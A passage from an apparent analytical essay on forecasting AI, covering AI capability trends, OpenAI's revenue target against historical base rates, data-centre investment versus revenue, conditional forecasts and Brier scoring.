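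METR's November update found a similar weakness. Its staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful. Epoch AI also tried six recent models on its own everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Fable 5.2 and Astra roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index but were 17 points apart on this work, so a trend in the index can miss differences that an employer would notice.

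These findings are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI can speed up research a good deal without coming up with the ideas. Suppose AI does 60% of the work six times as fast and none of the rest. The whole job then takes 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 6, or half the original time, so progress doubles. But even if AI did its 60% instantly, progress would be only 2.5 times as fast. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more of the remaining 40%, and Epoch AI's test is evidence that in 2026 it could not yet do some of the most important parts. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

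AI performance on companies' internal tasks also lags behind the benchmark trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such figures with extrapolations of METR's trend and finds that, at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because employees who know the code finish tasks much sooner than the newcomers METR timed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the trend between June and October. This slower growth is stronger evidence against the trend than the gap is, though it covers only four months.

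For well-specified tasks, METR's finding is a reason to trust the recent trend over the long one and to widen the range upwards. A one-year forecast could reasonably centre on 8-fold to 15-fold growth in the time horizon, with 3-fold and 64-fold both inside the range. Epoch AI's results are a reason not to use the time horizon trend at all for research that depends on judgement. Forecasters would need results from the same test on several generations of models before they could extrapolate a trend. Until then, they should give a wide range based on the few results available.

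## A published example: OpenAI's revenue target against three base rates

Revenue links adoption to investment. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) used the growth of past companies to judge whether OpenAI could meet its 2029 revenue target. Both work for Counterpoint Global, an investment team at Morgan Stanley, and write for investors. They publish their reference classes and sample sizes, so readers can redo most of the arithmetic.

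### The target and the growth record

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of $145 billion in 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. Revenue would have to grow 39-fold in five years, or 108% a year.

Mauboussin and Callahan used a reference class of US public companies with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion (in 2024 dollars) at the start of any five-year period between 1950 and 2024. This gave them 18,897 five-year records. Sales grew by an average of 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points, and no company reached 108%.

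They grouped companies by size because large ones find it harder to double their sales. The approach comes from a collection of base rates that they and Darius Majd compiled at Credit Suisse in 2016, which the finance site Moontower calls the definitive reference for practitioners. But classes based on sales did poorly in tests by Theising and colleagues. The class also covers every industry, so it compares OpenAI with supermarket chains.

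OpenAI expected sales of about $13 billion in 2025 and had projected $200 billion for 2030, so Mauboussin and Callahan repeated the exercise from the later starting point. The projection now required growth of 72.7% a year. None of almost 3,700 records for companies with $10 billion to $15 billion in sales showed growth that fast, and neither did any of more than 16,400 records for companies with at least $6.5 billion. The odd $6.5 billion cut-off suggests that they lowered the minimum until going any further would have included a company that grew that fast. This is a fair way to show how widely the result holds, but a forecaster who sets a class's boundary this way will nearly always find that nothing in the class succeeded.

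### Replacing zero with a small number

Mauboussin and Callahan propose starting from the base rate and updating it with Bayes' theorem:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) ÷ P(B)

Here A is the event that OpenAI meets its target, and B is new evidence, such as a year of strong sales. P(A) is the probability before the evidence, and P(A | B) is the probability after it. If P(A) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence, so the forecast for 2029 would stay at zero even if OpenAI earned $140 billion in 2028. A record with no successes shows that success is rare, not that it is impossible, so the forecaster needs to start with a small positive probability.

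An endnote gives two formulas for it, where N is the number of records. The first is 3 ÷ N, the rule of thumb that also gives an upper limit for laws that have never passed. If the true chance of success is p, the chance of seeing no success in N independent records is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ N, so any higher value of p is hard to reconcile with seeing no success. With 18,897 records, the limit is about 0.02%.

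The second formula, 1 ÷ (N + 2), comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives a single best estimate of about 0.005%, which is about a third of the ceiling given by the first formula.

### How many cases the record really contains

Both formulas assume independent records, but these records overlap. A company that stayed in the size range for several years contributes one record starting in 1990, another starting in 1991 and so on, and each shares four of its five years with the next. The 18,897 records come from only 2,229 companies, about 8.5 records per company.

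Counting each company once raises the ceiling from about 0.02% to about 0.13%, and the single estimate from 0.005% to 0.045%. Mauboussin and Callahan write that both methods give less than 0.1%, but with this count the ceiling is higher than that. The right number of cases is uncertain. One company can have a good decade and a bad one, which is a reason to count it more than once. But companies also go through the same recessions and industry booms, so there may be fewer independent cases than a simple count suggests.

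Overlap matters less than relevance. Adding 10,000 slow-growing water utilities to the sample would lower both estimates without adding any information about OpenAI. A narrower class would raise them. OpenAI's revenue grew by 270% in 2024, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025). Suppose that 50 of the 2,229 companies had also more than doubled their sales just before their five years began, and that none of them kept it up. The ceiling would then be 6% and the single estimate 1.9%. The figure of 50 is invented, but the real one is probably small. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls growth of over 100% a year extremely rare for technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

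The sample also leaves out private and foreign companies, including ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. FutureSearch lists how long several firms took to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. ByteDance took six years, from 2017 to 2023, so its revenue more than doubled each year on average. It started from a lower level than OpenAI did in 2024, which makes doubling easier, but it is still the closest precedent on the list. The list can't be used to estimate a success rate, because its other completed cases are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook, and it omits every company that set out to reach $100 billion and failed.

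### Why "9.5 standard deviations" misleads

In the report, OpenAI's target is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average, calculated as (108 − 7.0) ÷ 10.6. If growth rates followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance of a result that high would be about 1 in 10²¹.

Growth rates have fat tails, so extreme results are much more common than the bell curve implies. Mauboussin and Callahan acknowledge this in another endnote, where they report that one company in a thousand grew by 55% to 60% a year. That is about 19 cases in a sample of 18,897 records, while the bell curve predicts 0.05. The bell curve therefore underestimates the number of cases by a factor of nearly 400 at about half the growth rate OpenAI needs. Nobody can measure the error at 108%, the rate OpenAI needs, because the sample has no records at that rate.

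The number of standard deviations also depends on the choice of scale. Because growth compounds, analysts often work with its logarithm, and on that scale the target is only about 6.7 standard deviations above the average. Assuming a bell curve, success would be about ten billion times as likely as on the original scale. The count of no successes among 2,229 companies has neither problem, so it is the better figure to quote.

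### Fast adoption and late projects

Mauboussin and Callahan use two other records to adjust the estimate. The first is how quickly earlier products spread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas Facebook took four and a half years and mobile phones took 16. They treat this as a reason to raise the estimate, but note that many users pay nothing. Adoption times for famous products don't show how far to raise it. For that, a forecaster would need to know how much more common such fast adoption is among companies that meet huge revenue targets than among those that miss them.

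The second base rate, for large projects, lowers the estimate. OpenAI can sell more only if somebody builds the data centres, and Stargate, its venture with Oracle and others, is expected to spend up to $500 billion by 2029. Flyvbjerg has collected the results of 16,000 large projects in 136 countries. Of these, 47.9% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits. Mauboussin and Callahan add that modular designs, which data centre builders increasingly use, tend to do better than one-off ones.

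Multiplying the chance of success by 8.5% would be a mistake, because a data centre that opens six months late can still earn money in 2029. If an overrun in cost or time halved the chance of meeting the target, the adjustment would be

0.085 × 1 + 0.915 × 0.5 = 0.54

and the estimate would fall by about half. Even that may be too much. The companies in the growth record also built factories and networks late and over budget, so their growth rates already include the effect of ordinary delays. Flyvbjerg's figures should lower the estimate only to the extent that OpenAI depends more on construction than those companies did. It very likely does, since it needs far more computing power than existed when it set the target.

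### The step they left out

Mauboussin and Callahan conclude that OpenAI has a low probability of meeting its target and name the evidence that should move the estimate up or down, but they never compute a final probability. The calculation is short if the forecaster works with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if OpenAI meets the target than if it misses. The table starts from 1 ÷ (N + 2) for each of three versions of the reference class and applies two possible ratios, each covering all the evidence.

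| Reference class | Starting estimate | With a ratio of 10 | With a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,897 overlapping records | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 2,229 companies, counted once | 0.045% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 50 fast-growing companies (invented number) | 1.9% | 16% | 66% |

A ratio of 100 is hard to defend in the last row, because the forecaster has already used OpenAI's fast growth to choose the class and should not count it again. Even so, the answers range from practically impossible to more likely than not. The authors may have stopped at "low probability" because any ratio would have been a guess. But that phrase could mean 0.01% or 10%, and an investor would treat those very differently.

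### Inflation, the right class and groundbreaking technologies

Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), a follow-up published in May, addresses three of the questions readers raised about the report. Its legal notice describes the material as "not impartial".

The growth rates in the February report include inflation, although the size ranges are in 2024 dollars. Rising prices made past companies seem to grow faster than they did, especially in the 1970s. Removing inflation would take a few percentage points off both the historical rates and OpenAI's target, which hardly matters when the target is 108%.

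The reference class may also have been the wrong one. The follow-up cites as a point in OpenAI's favour that businesses built on intangible assets, such as software and patents, can grow fast. *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates*, a 2021 report summarised by the fund manager Eaton Vance, found that companies with the most intangible assets grew faster on average. Their growth also varied more, because they can lose their market just as quickly. Greater variation makes extreme results more likely in both directions. OpenAI fits this class awkwardly, since it sells software but depends on very expensive buildings and chips.

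Readers also asked about groundbreaking technologies, and the follow-up replies that there have been many disruptive innovations since 1950. This is a good answer, because the record already includes companies that sold computers, mobile phones and internet services. Anyone who wants to exclude OpenAI from the class has to argue that AI will outsell all of those at the same stage, not just that it is revolutionary. The follow-up adds that most of the companies with the fastest sales growth on record grew by buying other companies, so there are even fewer precedents for growing this fast from a company's own products than the totals suggest. It concludes that the forecasts are highly improbable by historical standards, but that past results do not rule them out.

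### What OpenAI has earned since

OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50% from the second. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, puts the annual run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations.

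If fourth-quarter revenue is one-fourth of that run rate, revenue for 2026 will be about $35 billion. The table compares this with a path that grows by 108% every year.

| Year | Steady path to the target, $ billion | OpenAI's revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 7.7 | About 13 |
| 2026 | 16 | About 35 |
| 2027 | 33 | |
| 2028 | 70 | |
| 2029 | 145 | |

OpenAI is about a year ahead of the steady path and now needs to grow by 61% a year for three years. Its lead is less impressive than it looks, because fast-growing companies usually slow down, so any realistic route to the target would have the highest growth rates at the start. But OpenAI could still come close to the target if its growth slowed quite sharply. Growth of 90%, then 60%, then 35% would bring revenue to $144 billion in 2029. The starting estimates of well under 1% are hard to defend after these results,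 though the published base rates do not cover three-year growth from $35 billion, and a new reference class for that question would contain even fewer companies.

OpenAI's own trend would have been the better guide over one year. Epoch AI (2025) calculated that OpenAI's revenue run rate had grown 3.2-fold a year since the end of 2023 and stood at $13 billion in August 2025. Another year at that pace would have made it about $42 billion, and You and Bye report that it was over $40 billion in August 2026. By the end of November, however, the trend implied $61 billion. Extended to August 2029, it gives about $1.4 trillion, nearly ten times the target, so it cannot replace the record of how other companies' growth slowed.

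Two flat months are weak evidence about 2029, and run rate is an informal measure that OpenAI declined to explain to Forlini. OpenAI's spending is a more serious concern. In February, Mauboussin and Callahan cited an expected cash outflow of $17 billion for 2026 and noted that such growth would almost certainly require outside capital. The latest projection is $45 billion, and OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, although it reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

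In You and Bye's figures, Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its share, so their run rates are not directly comparable. Growth this fast is evidence that an AI company can break the historical record, but some of it came from customers OpenAI might otherwise have won.

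By September, OpenAI had raised its 2030 revenue projection from $200 billion to $350 billion, according to 鲍 (2026), *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, a Chinese news article citing the *Financial Times*. It projected $36 billion for 2026, so reaching the new target requires growth of about 77% a year for four years. A forecaster who asks only whether OpenAI will "meet its target" would therefore now be answering a harder question than the one Mauboussin and Callahan examined.

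## Making the four forecasts fit together

The forecasts for adoption, investment, regulation and capability growth are each based on different precedents, so they may not be compatible with one another.

When two reference classes give different answers about the same quantity, the forecaster can pool them. For example, past upswings in investment suggest that the AI boom will peak by 2030, while whole eras of building suggest that it will continue past 2032. Conflicting forecasts of different quantities, such as a sum of money and a share of workers, cannot be pooled. Suppose one set of precedents implies that companies will spend trillions of dollars on data centres and earn a normal return, and another implies that customers will pay little for AI. The forecaster then has to revise one of the forecasts or the assumption that makes them incompatible.

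### How the components affect one another

| Link | How it works | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to adoption | Better systems can do more tasks, so more people use them | Organisations change slowly |
| Adoption to revenue | People and firms pay for what they use | Many users pay nothing, and prices fall |
| Revenue and expectations to investment | Companies spend what they earn and borrow against what they hope to earn | Lenders lose confidence |
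| Investment to capability | Companies buy chips to train models and run experiments | Extra computing power may bring smaller improvements |
| Regulation to all of them | Rules can delay releases, restrict uses or stop construction | Rules may be light, late or absent |

Investment depends heavily on expectations, which can change much faster than revenue. *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which high share prices support rapid investment. As AI takes over work, income moves from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it. Their savings make it cheaper for companies to raise money, which helps justify the high prices. Investors in this model are rational, but the high prices last only as long as their beliefs stay coordinated. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast capability would grow could therefore still be wrong about investment.

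A fall in demand could also spread from one company to the next. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that the large cloud companies depend on a few AI developers, and that data centre owners and their lenders depend on the cloud companies. A cloud company that needed less capacity could leave its rented sites and keep the ones it owns. The credit rating agency Moody's puts the cloud companies' lease commitments at about $970 billion, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets. Investors seem to have noticed, because shares in data centre property companies used to move about half as much as the stock market and now move about as much as it does.

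Some of the effects that link the forecasts take years to appear. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) note, heavy investment typically comes before measurable productivity gains when a general-purpose technology spreads. A forecast can therefore combine heavy spending with small gains in 2026, but it can't combine heavy spending until 2032, small gains in 2035 and good profits for investors without contradiction.

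Strict regulation might slow AI adoption in hospitals, while clear liability rules might persuade a cautious firm to start using AI. Fast capability growth can also make new laws more likely. The incident-reporting law that had roughly a 10% chance of passing by the end of 2028 would hardly affect the other forecasts, because reports take little work to write. A national ban on new data centres would change all of them. To fit the forecasts together, the forecaster therefore needs the probability of rules strong enough to change another forecast, which may be much lower than the probability of any AI law.

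### Comparing spending with revenue

The simplest test is an accounting check, which compares the revenue that the investment forecast requires with the revenue that the adoption forecast implies. For any asset, the revenue needed to recover its cost, pay investors a return and cover running expenses is

revenue needed per year = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−L)) ÷ margin

Here r is the yearly return, L is the asset's life in years, and the margin is the share of revenue left after running expenses.

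EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) describes an October update of Van Nieuwerburgh's projection. The update puts US investment from 2025 to 2032 at nearly $9 trillion, down from $10.3 trillion in September. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that the computing equipment, about two thirds of the total, will last six years. At a 10% return, $6 trillion of equipment has to bring in $1.38 trillion a year. If the other $3 trillion, for buildings and power supply, lasts 20 years, it has to bring in another $0.35 trillion a year. At a 50% margin, earning both amounts takes about $3.5 trillion in revenue a year.

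Van Nieuwerburgh's own figure is $3.55 trillion a year once the sites are fully running. It rises to $5.38 trillion if the margin is one third, and to $5.7 trillion if the equipment lasts only three years.

Other published estimates measure different things, so they should not be averaged with Van Nieuwerburgh's or with each other. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026), a *Fortune* article, reports a calculation by the research firm Gartner that data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total through 2030 and will earn at most $3.6 trillion. *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (The National, 2026) reports that the consultancy Bain thinks the industry needs that much to justify its data centres. Gartner adds up several years and Bain assumes worldwide spending of up to $1.5 trillion a year, while Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is for one year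 and for US capacity only.

PIMCO's *The Economics of AI Scale* calculates that if 4.9 billion people, more than half of the world's population, used AI every month and each brought in $20 a month, the industry would earn about $1.2 trillion a year. That is only a third of the $3.55 trillion in revenue that US data centres alone would need. Each user would have to bring in about $60 a month to reach that amount.

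The earlier forecast of working hours gives another estimate. In mid-2026, US workers saved about 21 minutes for each hour in which they used generative AI. On the recent trend, they would use it in 24% of their working hours by mid-2032 and save about 8.5% of their working time. US employers pay roughly $16 trillion a year in wages and benefits, which would be about $20 trillion by then if pay grew by 4% a year. The time saved would be worth about $1.7 trillion, which is less than half of the $3.55 trillion even if employers handed all of it to AI companies.

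This estimate leaves out foreign customers, consumers, advertising and work that AI does on its own. A program that repairs software overnight adds nothing to the hours in which people use AI, but its owner may pay a lot for it. For investors to earn 10%, more than half of the revenue has to come from sources like these. A forecaster who expects that should say so and look for evidence outside the usual adoption surveys, which will not contain any.

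The same check on current figures looks much better. *New data suggests AI investments are starting to pay off* reports an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that AI revenue outside China was $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $21 billion of depreciation on AI infrastructure. It was the second quarter in a row in which revenue exceeded depreciation. But depreciation excludes running expenses and any return for investors, and it is about to rise. If two thirds of the $800 billion or more that the five largest builders plan to spend in 2026 goes on equipment that lasts six years and the rest on assets that last 20, that spending will add about $25 billion to depreciation every quarter. Some of it is not for AI, but revenue still has to about double to keep up with depreciation.

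If the check fails, the forecaster can raise the revenue forecast, lower the investment forecast, or keep both and predict losses. Predicting losses is reasonable, given what happened to railroad investors. The check rules out only the combination of high spending, modest revenue and a normal return.

### Conditional forecasts

The accounting check compares amounts of money. To compare probabilities, the forecaster needs conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one outcome assuming another has occurred.

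Suppose a forecaster defines a fast outcome for each component and gives each a 20% chance. If the four were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Now suppose that fast adoption has a 60% chance if capability grows fast, that continued heavy investment has a 60% chance if both of those happen, and that early regulation has a 50% chance if all three do. The chance of all four is then

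0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.6%

That is more than 22 times as likely, even though each separate forecast is still 20%.

The links also make slow outcomes more likely to occur together. If capability growth and adoption each have a 20% chance of being fast, and fast adoption has a 60% chance when capability grows fast, then it must have a 10% chance when capability does not. The chance that neither is fast is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, compared with 64% if they were independent. A forecaster who treats the components as independent will therefore overestimate the chance that some are fast and others are not.

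Asking a conditional question in both directions is an easy way to find mistakes, because the two answers have to be consistent. In this example, capability growth and adoption each have a 20% chance of being fast. If fast capability growth gives fast adoption a 60% chance, then fast adoption must also give fast capability growth a 60% chance. A forecaster who thinks the second number should be 30% has to change one of the others.

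The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way to find the most useful conditions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate a great deal and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. A conditional tree arranges such questions in order, with a branch for each answer.

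Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if the event did or did not happen. From these answers, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster should expect their estimate to change once they learn the answer. The value is low for an event that would change the estimate a lot but almost certainly won't happen.

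Nine of the 13 new questions tested scored higher than each of the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. For questions that would take until 2050 or 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

One of the best-scoring new questions, about revenue from deep learning (the method behind current AI models), scored 1.68% of the maximum possible value, while the best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. This suggests that revenue can be informative about more than investment. But even the top question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale, scored only 6.34%, so answering any one question would leave most of the uncertainty.

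The evidence is limited because only eight people rated the questions, and they worked quickly while judging small probabilities many decades ahead. They also rated how much they expected to change their minds, which nobody can check until the answers are known. The process also took more than 20 interviews. The researchers suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions, which would suit a forecast with four components. Two people who disagree about investment could each name one result on capability or adoption that would change their forecast.

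### Calculating everything in one model

The number of conditional forecasts grows quickly. Four components with two possible outcomes each have 16 combinations, and forecasting each of several years adds many more. A joint model calculates all the quantities from one set of equations, so forecasters don't have to estimate each probability separately.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of this kind, with three modules. In the AI development module, investment pays for chips and research. These add to effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The automation module converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the amount of digital labour available for each. The macroeconomic module then calculates how much the economy produces, and some of that output goes back into AI investment.

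Users can change settings such as the computing power needed to automate all work or the cost of expanding production quickly. Each run gives consistent paths for investment, automation and economic growth, because the same equations produce all three.

That consistency depends on strong assumptions. The basic version of *GATE* has a single planner who foresees the future and chooses investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Real companies compete, and Rungcharoenkitkul's model of that competition suggests they invest well above the efficient level. An optional setting in *GATE* allows for underinvestment when companies ignore how their research benefits others. Another adds uncertainty about how much computing power automation requires, which would tend to reduce investment. Epoch AI left rival market structures for later work, so the model is better at showing what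 investment would be worthwhile than what companies will do.

*GATE* also leaves out shortages of training data and the appearance of new kinds of work. Computing power leads directly to automated tasks, with no separate stage for the years a firm may take to reorganise, and there is no separate module for regulation. Adoption and regulation are therefore much simpler in the model than in the historical record.

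A forecaster can still use such a model to test base rates by entering the investment forecast and looking for settings that also produce the adoption forecast. If every plausible setting gives far more automation than the adoption precedents allow, the two forecasts conflict. The delays that *GATE* leaves out could explain part of the difference, and the forecaster would have to judge whether they are long enough to explain all of it.

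### Inferring growth from investment

Data about one component can also help forecast another. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use companies' spending to work out how much AI must add to the economy for that spending to make sense.

They use the capex of the five largest builders. It was $155 billion in 2022, before the boom, and they expect it to total $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value every year, spending of $155 billion is just enough to maintain equipment worth $620 billion. In their model, the amount of equipment that a company wants is proportional to its productivity. They treat the boom as a response to a single jump in productivity shortly before 2024, which made companies want more equipment at once and then replace it as it wore out. The size of the jump is

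(2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

Wachter and Wachter conclude that a company that is not destroying value must expect AI to make its AI business about 2.7 times as productive. With a smaller increase, the company would lose money on its investment.

They then assume that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030. This gives three scenarios:

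| Scenario | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (no further jump) | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative (one more) | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity (two more) | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Only the moderate scenario follows from the investment data. The other two depend on the 50% chances, which Wachter and Wachter chose to express the greatest possible uncertainty. The range of 5% to 58% is therefore mostly an assumption about future capability. Even 5% is far above the estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom they cite. He started from the tasks that AI can do and found that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

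The figure of 2.7 is also uncertain, because no company has published a forecast of its capex for 2027. Wachter and Wachter estimated $1,090 billion from contracts and other disclosures, and that year makes up 44% of the total. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion they expect for 2026, the jump would be 2.4. The jump also varies by company, from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Slower depreciation would raise the extra GDP in the three scenarios to about 7%, 24% and 72%.

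The assumption that companies are not wasting money matters most. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending shows only what managers believe, that the boom could be a bubble, and that companies racing for the same market may build too much. Rungcharoenkitkul's estimates show how much overbuilding could matter. If AI investment is 1.5 times the efficient level, replacing the $2,452 billion with the efficient amount reduces the jump from 2.7 to 1.9. If it is three times the efficient level, the jump is only about 1.2. The extra GDP in the moderate scenario would fall from about 5% to about 3% in the first case and 0.6% in the second. Wachter and Wachter also give reasons why companies might invest too little, such as cautious managers or a wish to protect a monopoly, but the record of earlier infrastructure races makes overbuilding the greater concern.

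The adoption forecast provides a partly independent check on the scenarios. If the recent trend continues, generative AI would save US workers about 5.6% of all hours by mid-2030. If they used that time as productively as the rest, output would be about 6% higher, which is close to the moderate scenario. The transformative scenario would require AI to do much more work without people, or to speed up research.

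In the moderate scenario, yearly investment would fall by about 60%, from $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion, even though AI had succeeded, because companies would only be replacing equipment. Forecasters should therefore not treat a large fall in capex as proof that AI has failed, since it can also happen when the technology is useful and profitable.

Growth figures from the construction years can't confirm the inference, because building data centres raises GDP even if the owners never earn a profit. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that AI affects demand and supply at the same time, which makes economic signals harder to interpret. The size of the construction effect is also uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft attributes essentially all US growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure, while Wachter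 and Wachter attribute about a fifth of US growth over the year ending that quarter to it.

A forecaster who infers capability growth from investment should not then use that growth as a reason to expect more investment. Both forecasts come from the same data, so they will agree even if the companies investing are mistaken.

### When the links imply 45% and past booms imply 30%

Suppose fast capability growth has a 50% chance. A forecaster thinks the investment boom has a 70% chance of continuing if capability grows fast and a 20% chance if it does not. The overall chance that the boom continues is then

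0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

But suppose the record of past booms gives 30%. The forecaster could pool the two estimates, with a simple average giving 37.5%, but the capability forecast and the two conditional forecasts would still imply 45%. To make the numbers consistent, the forecaster must also change at least one of those three forecasts, or else drop the 30%.

| Revision | New numbers | What it assumes |
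|---|---|---|
| Raise the investment forecast | Boom continues: 45% | Past booms mostly lacked the fast technical progress expected of AI |
| Lower the capability forecast | Fast capability growth: 20% | The record of booms is better evidence about capability than AI's own trend |
| Lower one conditional forecast | Boom continues if capability grows fast: 40% | Investors often stop even when the technology keeps improving |
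| Lower both conditional forecasts | 50% with fast growth, 10% without | Booms end more easily than the forecaster thought, whatever the technology does |
| Compromise | Boom continues: 37.5%, and 55% if capability grows fast | Both sources contain some useful evidence |

Lowering only the 20% figure cannot work. Fast capability growth already contributes 35 percentage points, so the other figure would have to be negative.

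The capability forecast should usually be the last to change, because it rests on direct measurements of AI, while the record of booms contains few cases and is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve. Choosing between raising the investment forecast and lowering the conditional ones is harder, and depends on how often technology improved quickly during past booms. If it did so in only a fifth of them, the conditional forecasts of 70% and 20% would give exactly the 30% in the record. AI's better prospects of fast improvement would then justify raising the investment forecast to 45%. If it did so in half of them, the conditional forecasts would be too high to match the record and would have to fall.

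A forecaster can look this up, at least roughly. In the 1990s telecoms boom, engineers greatly increased how much data each fibre could carry, which made the glut worse. That case counts against the 70%. Checking the other booms the same way would take a few days and would be more useful than arguing over whether 45% or 30% feels right.

A further difficulty is that investment also affects capability. The original numbers give fast capability growth a 78% chance if the boom continues (35 ÷ 45) and a 27% chance if it does not (15 ÷ 55). The difference arises partly because capability growth attracts investment and partly because investment speeds up capability growth. Giving each outcome a date prevents the forecaster from counting the same effect twice. For example, capability growth in 2027 can affect spending in 2028, which can affect capability in 2029.

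The Forecasting Research Institute's idea of the value of information can help a forecaster decide which link to study first. In this example, learning whether capability will grow fast would move the investment forecast by 25 percentage points in either direction. Now suppose a strict AI law has a 10% chance of passing, and the boom has a 36% chance of continuing if it passes and a 46% chance if it doesn't. Learning that the law will pass would lower the forecast from 45% to 36%, and learning that it won't would raise it to 46%, an average move of 1.8 points. The forecaster should therefore spend far more time on capability, even if the law gets more news coverage.

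### More choices, more room for bias

Separate reference classes give a forecaster more ways to reach a favourite conclusion. If each component has three defensible classes, there are 81 possible combinations instead of three. Small biases also multiply, so raising each of four independent forecasts from 20% to 30% makes all four together about five times as likely, even though no single change looks unreasonable. The conditional forecasts add more numbers, most of which have no historical record.

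Supporters of splitting can reply that a single reference class involves the same judgements but hides them. Someone who says AI is like electricity is making claims about adoption, investment, regulation and capability, and if a critic disagrees, nobody can tell which claims the critic rejects. With four forecasts, two people may find they agree on adoption and regulation and differ only on whether investors will keep investing.

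Some evidence suggests that people with different overall views care about different things. In the study by McCaslin and colleagues, superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, while experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers had made AI systems safe. The groups were small, and the experts were also much more worried about AI, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of worry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts to find out why they disagreed about the danger.

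The reply is a good defence of splitting as a way to argue, but it does not remove the bias from the final number. Forecasters can limit that bias by choosing the reference classes for all four components before they calculate a combined result, or by having a different person choose each one. They can also publish the result for every reasonable combination. The accounting gap, for example, persists whether adoption follows its recent trend or the slower path of electric motors. In both cases, the time saved by US workers in 2032 would be worth $1.0 trillion to $1.7 trillion, far below the $3.55 trillion to $5.7 trillion that the data centres would need.

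The case for raising the investment forecast from 30% to 45% is much weaker, because it depends on which past booms the 30% is based on. Past upswings give a one-in-six chance that the AI boom will still be going in 2032, while whole eras of building give a three-in-four chance. The links are a reason to raise a forecast based on upswings but to lower one based on eras of building.

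## Scoring the forecasts and deciding when a precedent has failed

Four forecasts can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, so a forecaster has to compare each one with what happened. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The earlier 10% forecast for a federal incident-reporting law would score 0.01 if no law passed and 0.81 if one did. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, as Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench*, a test of AI forecasters.

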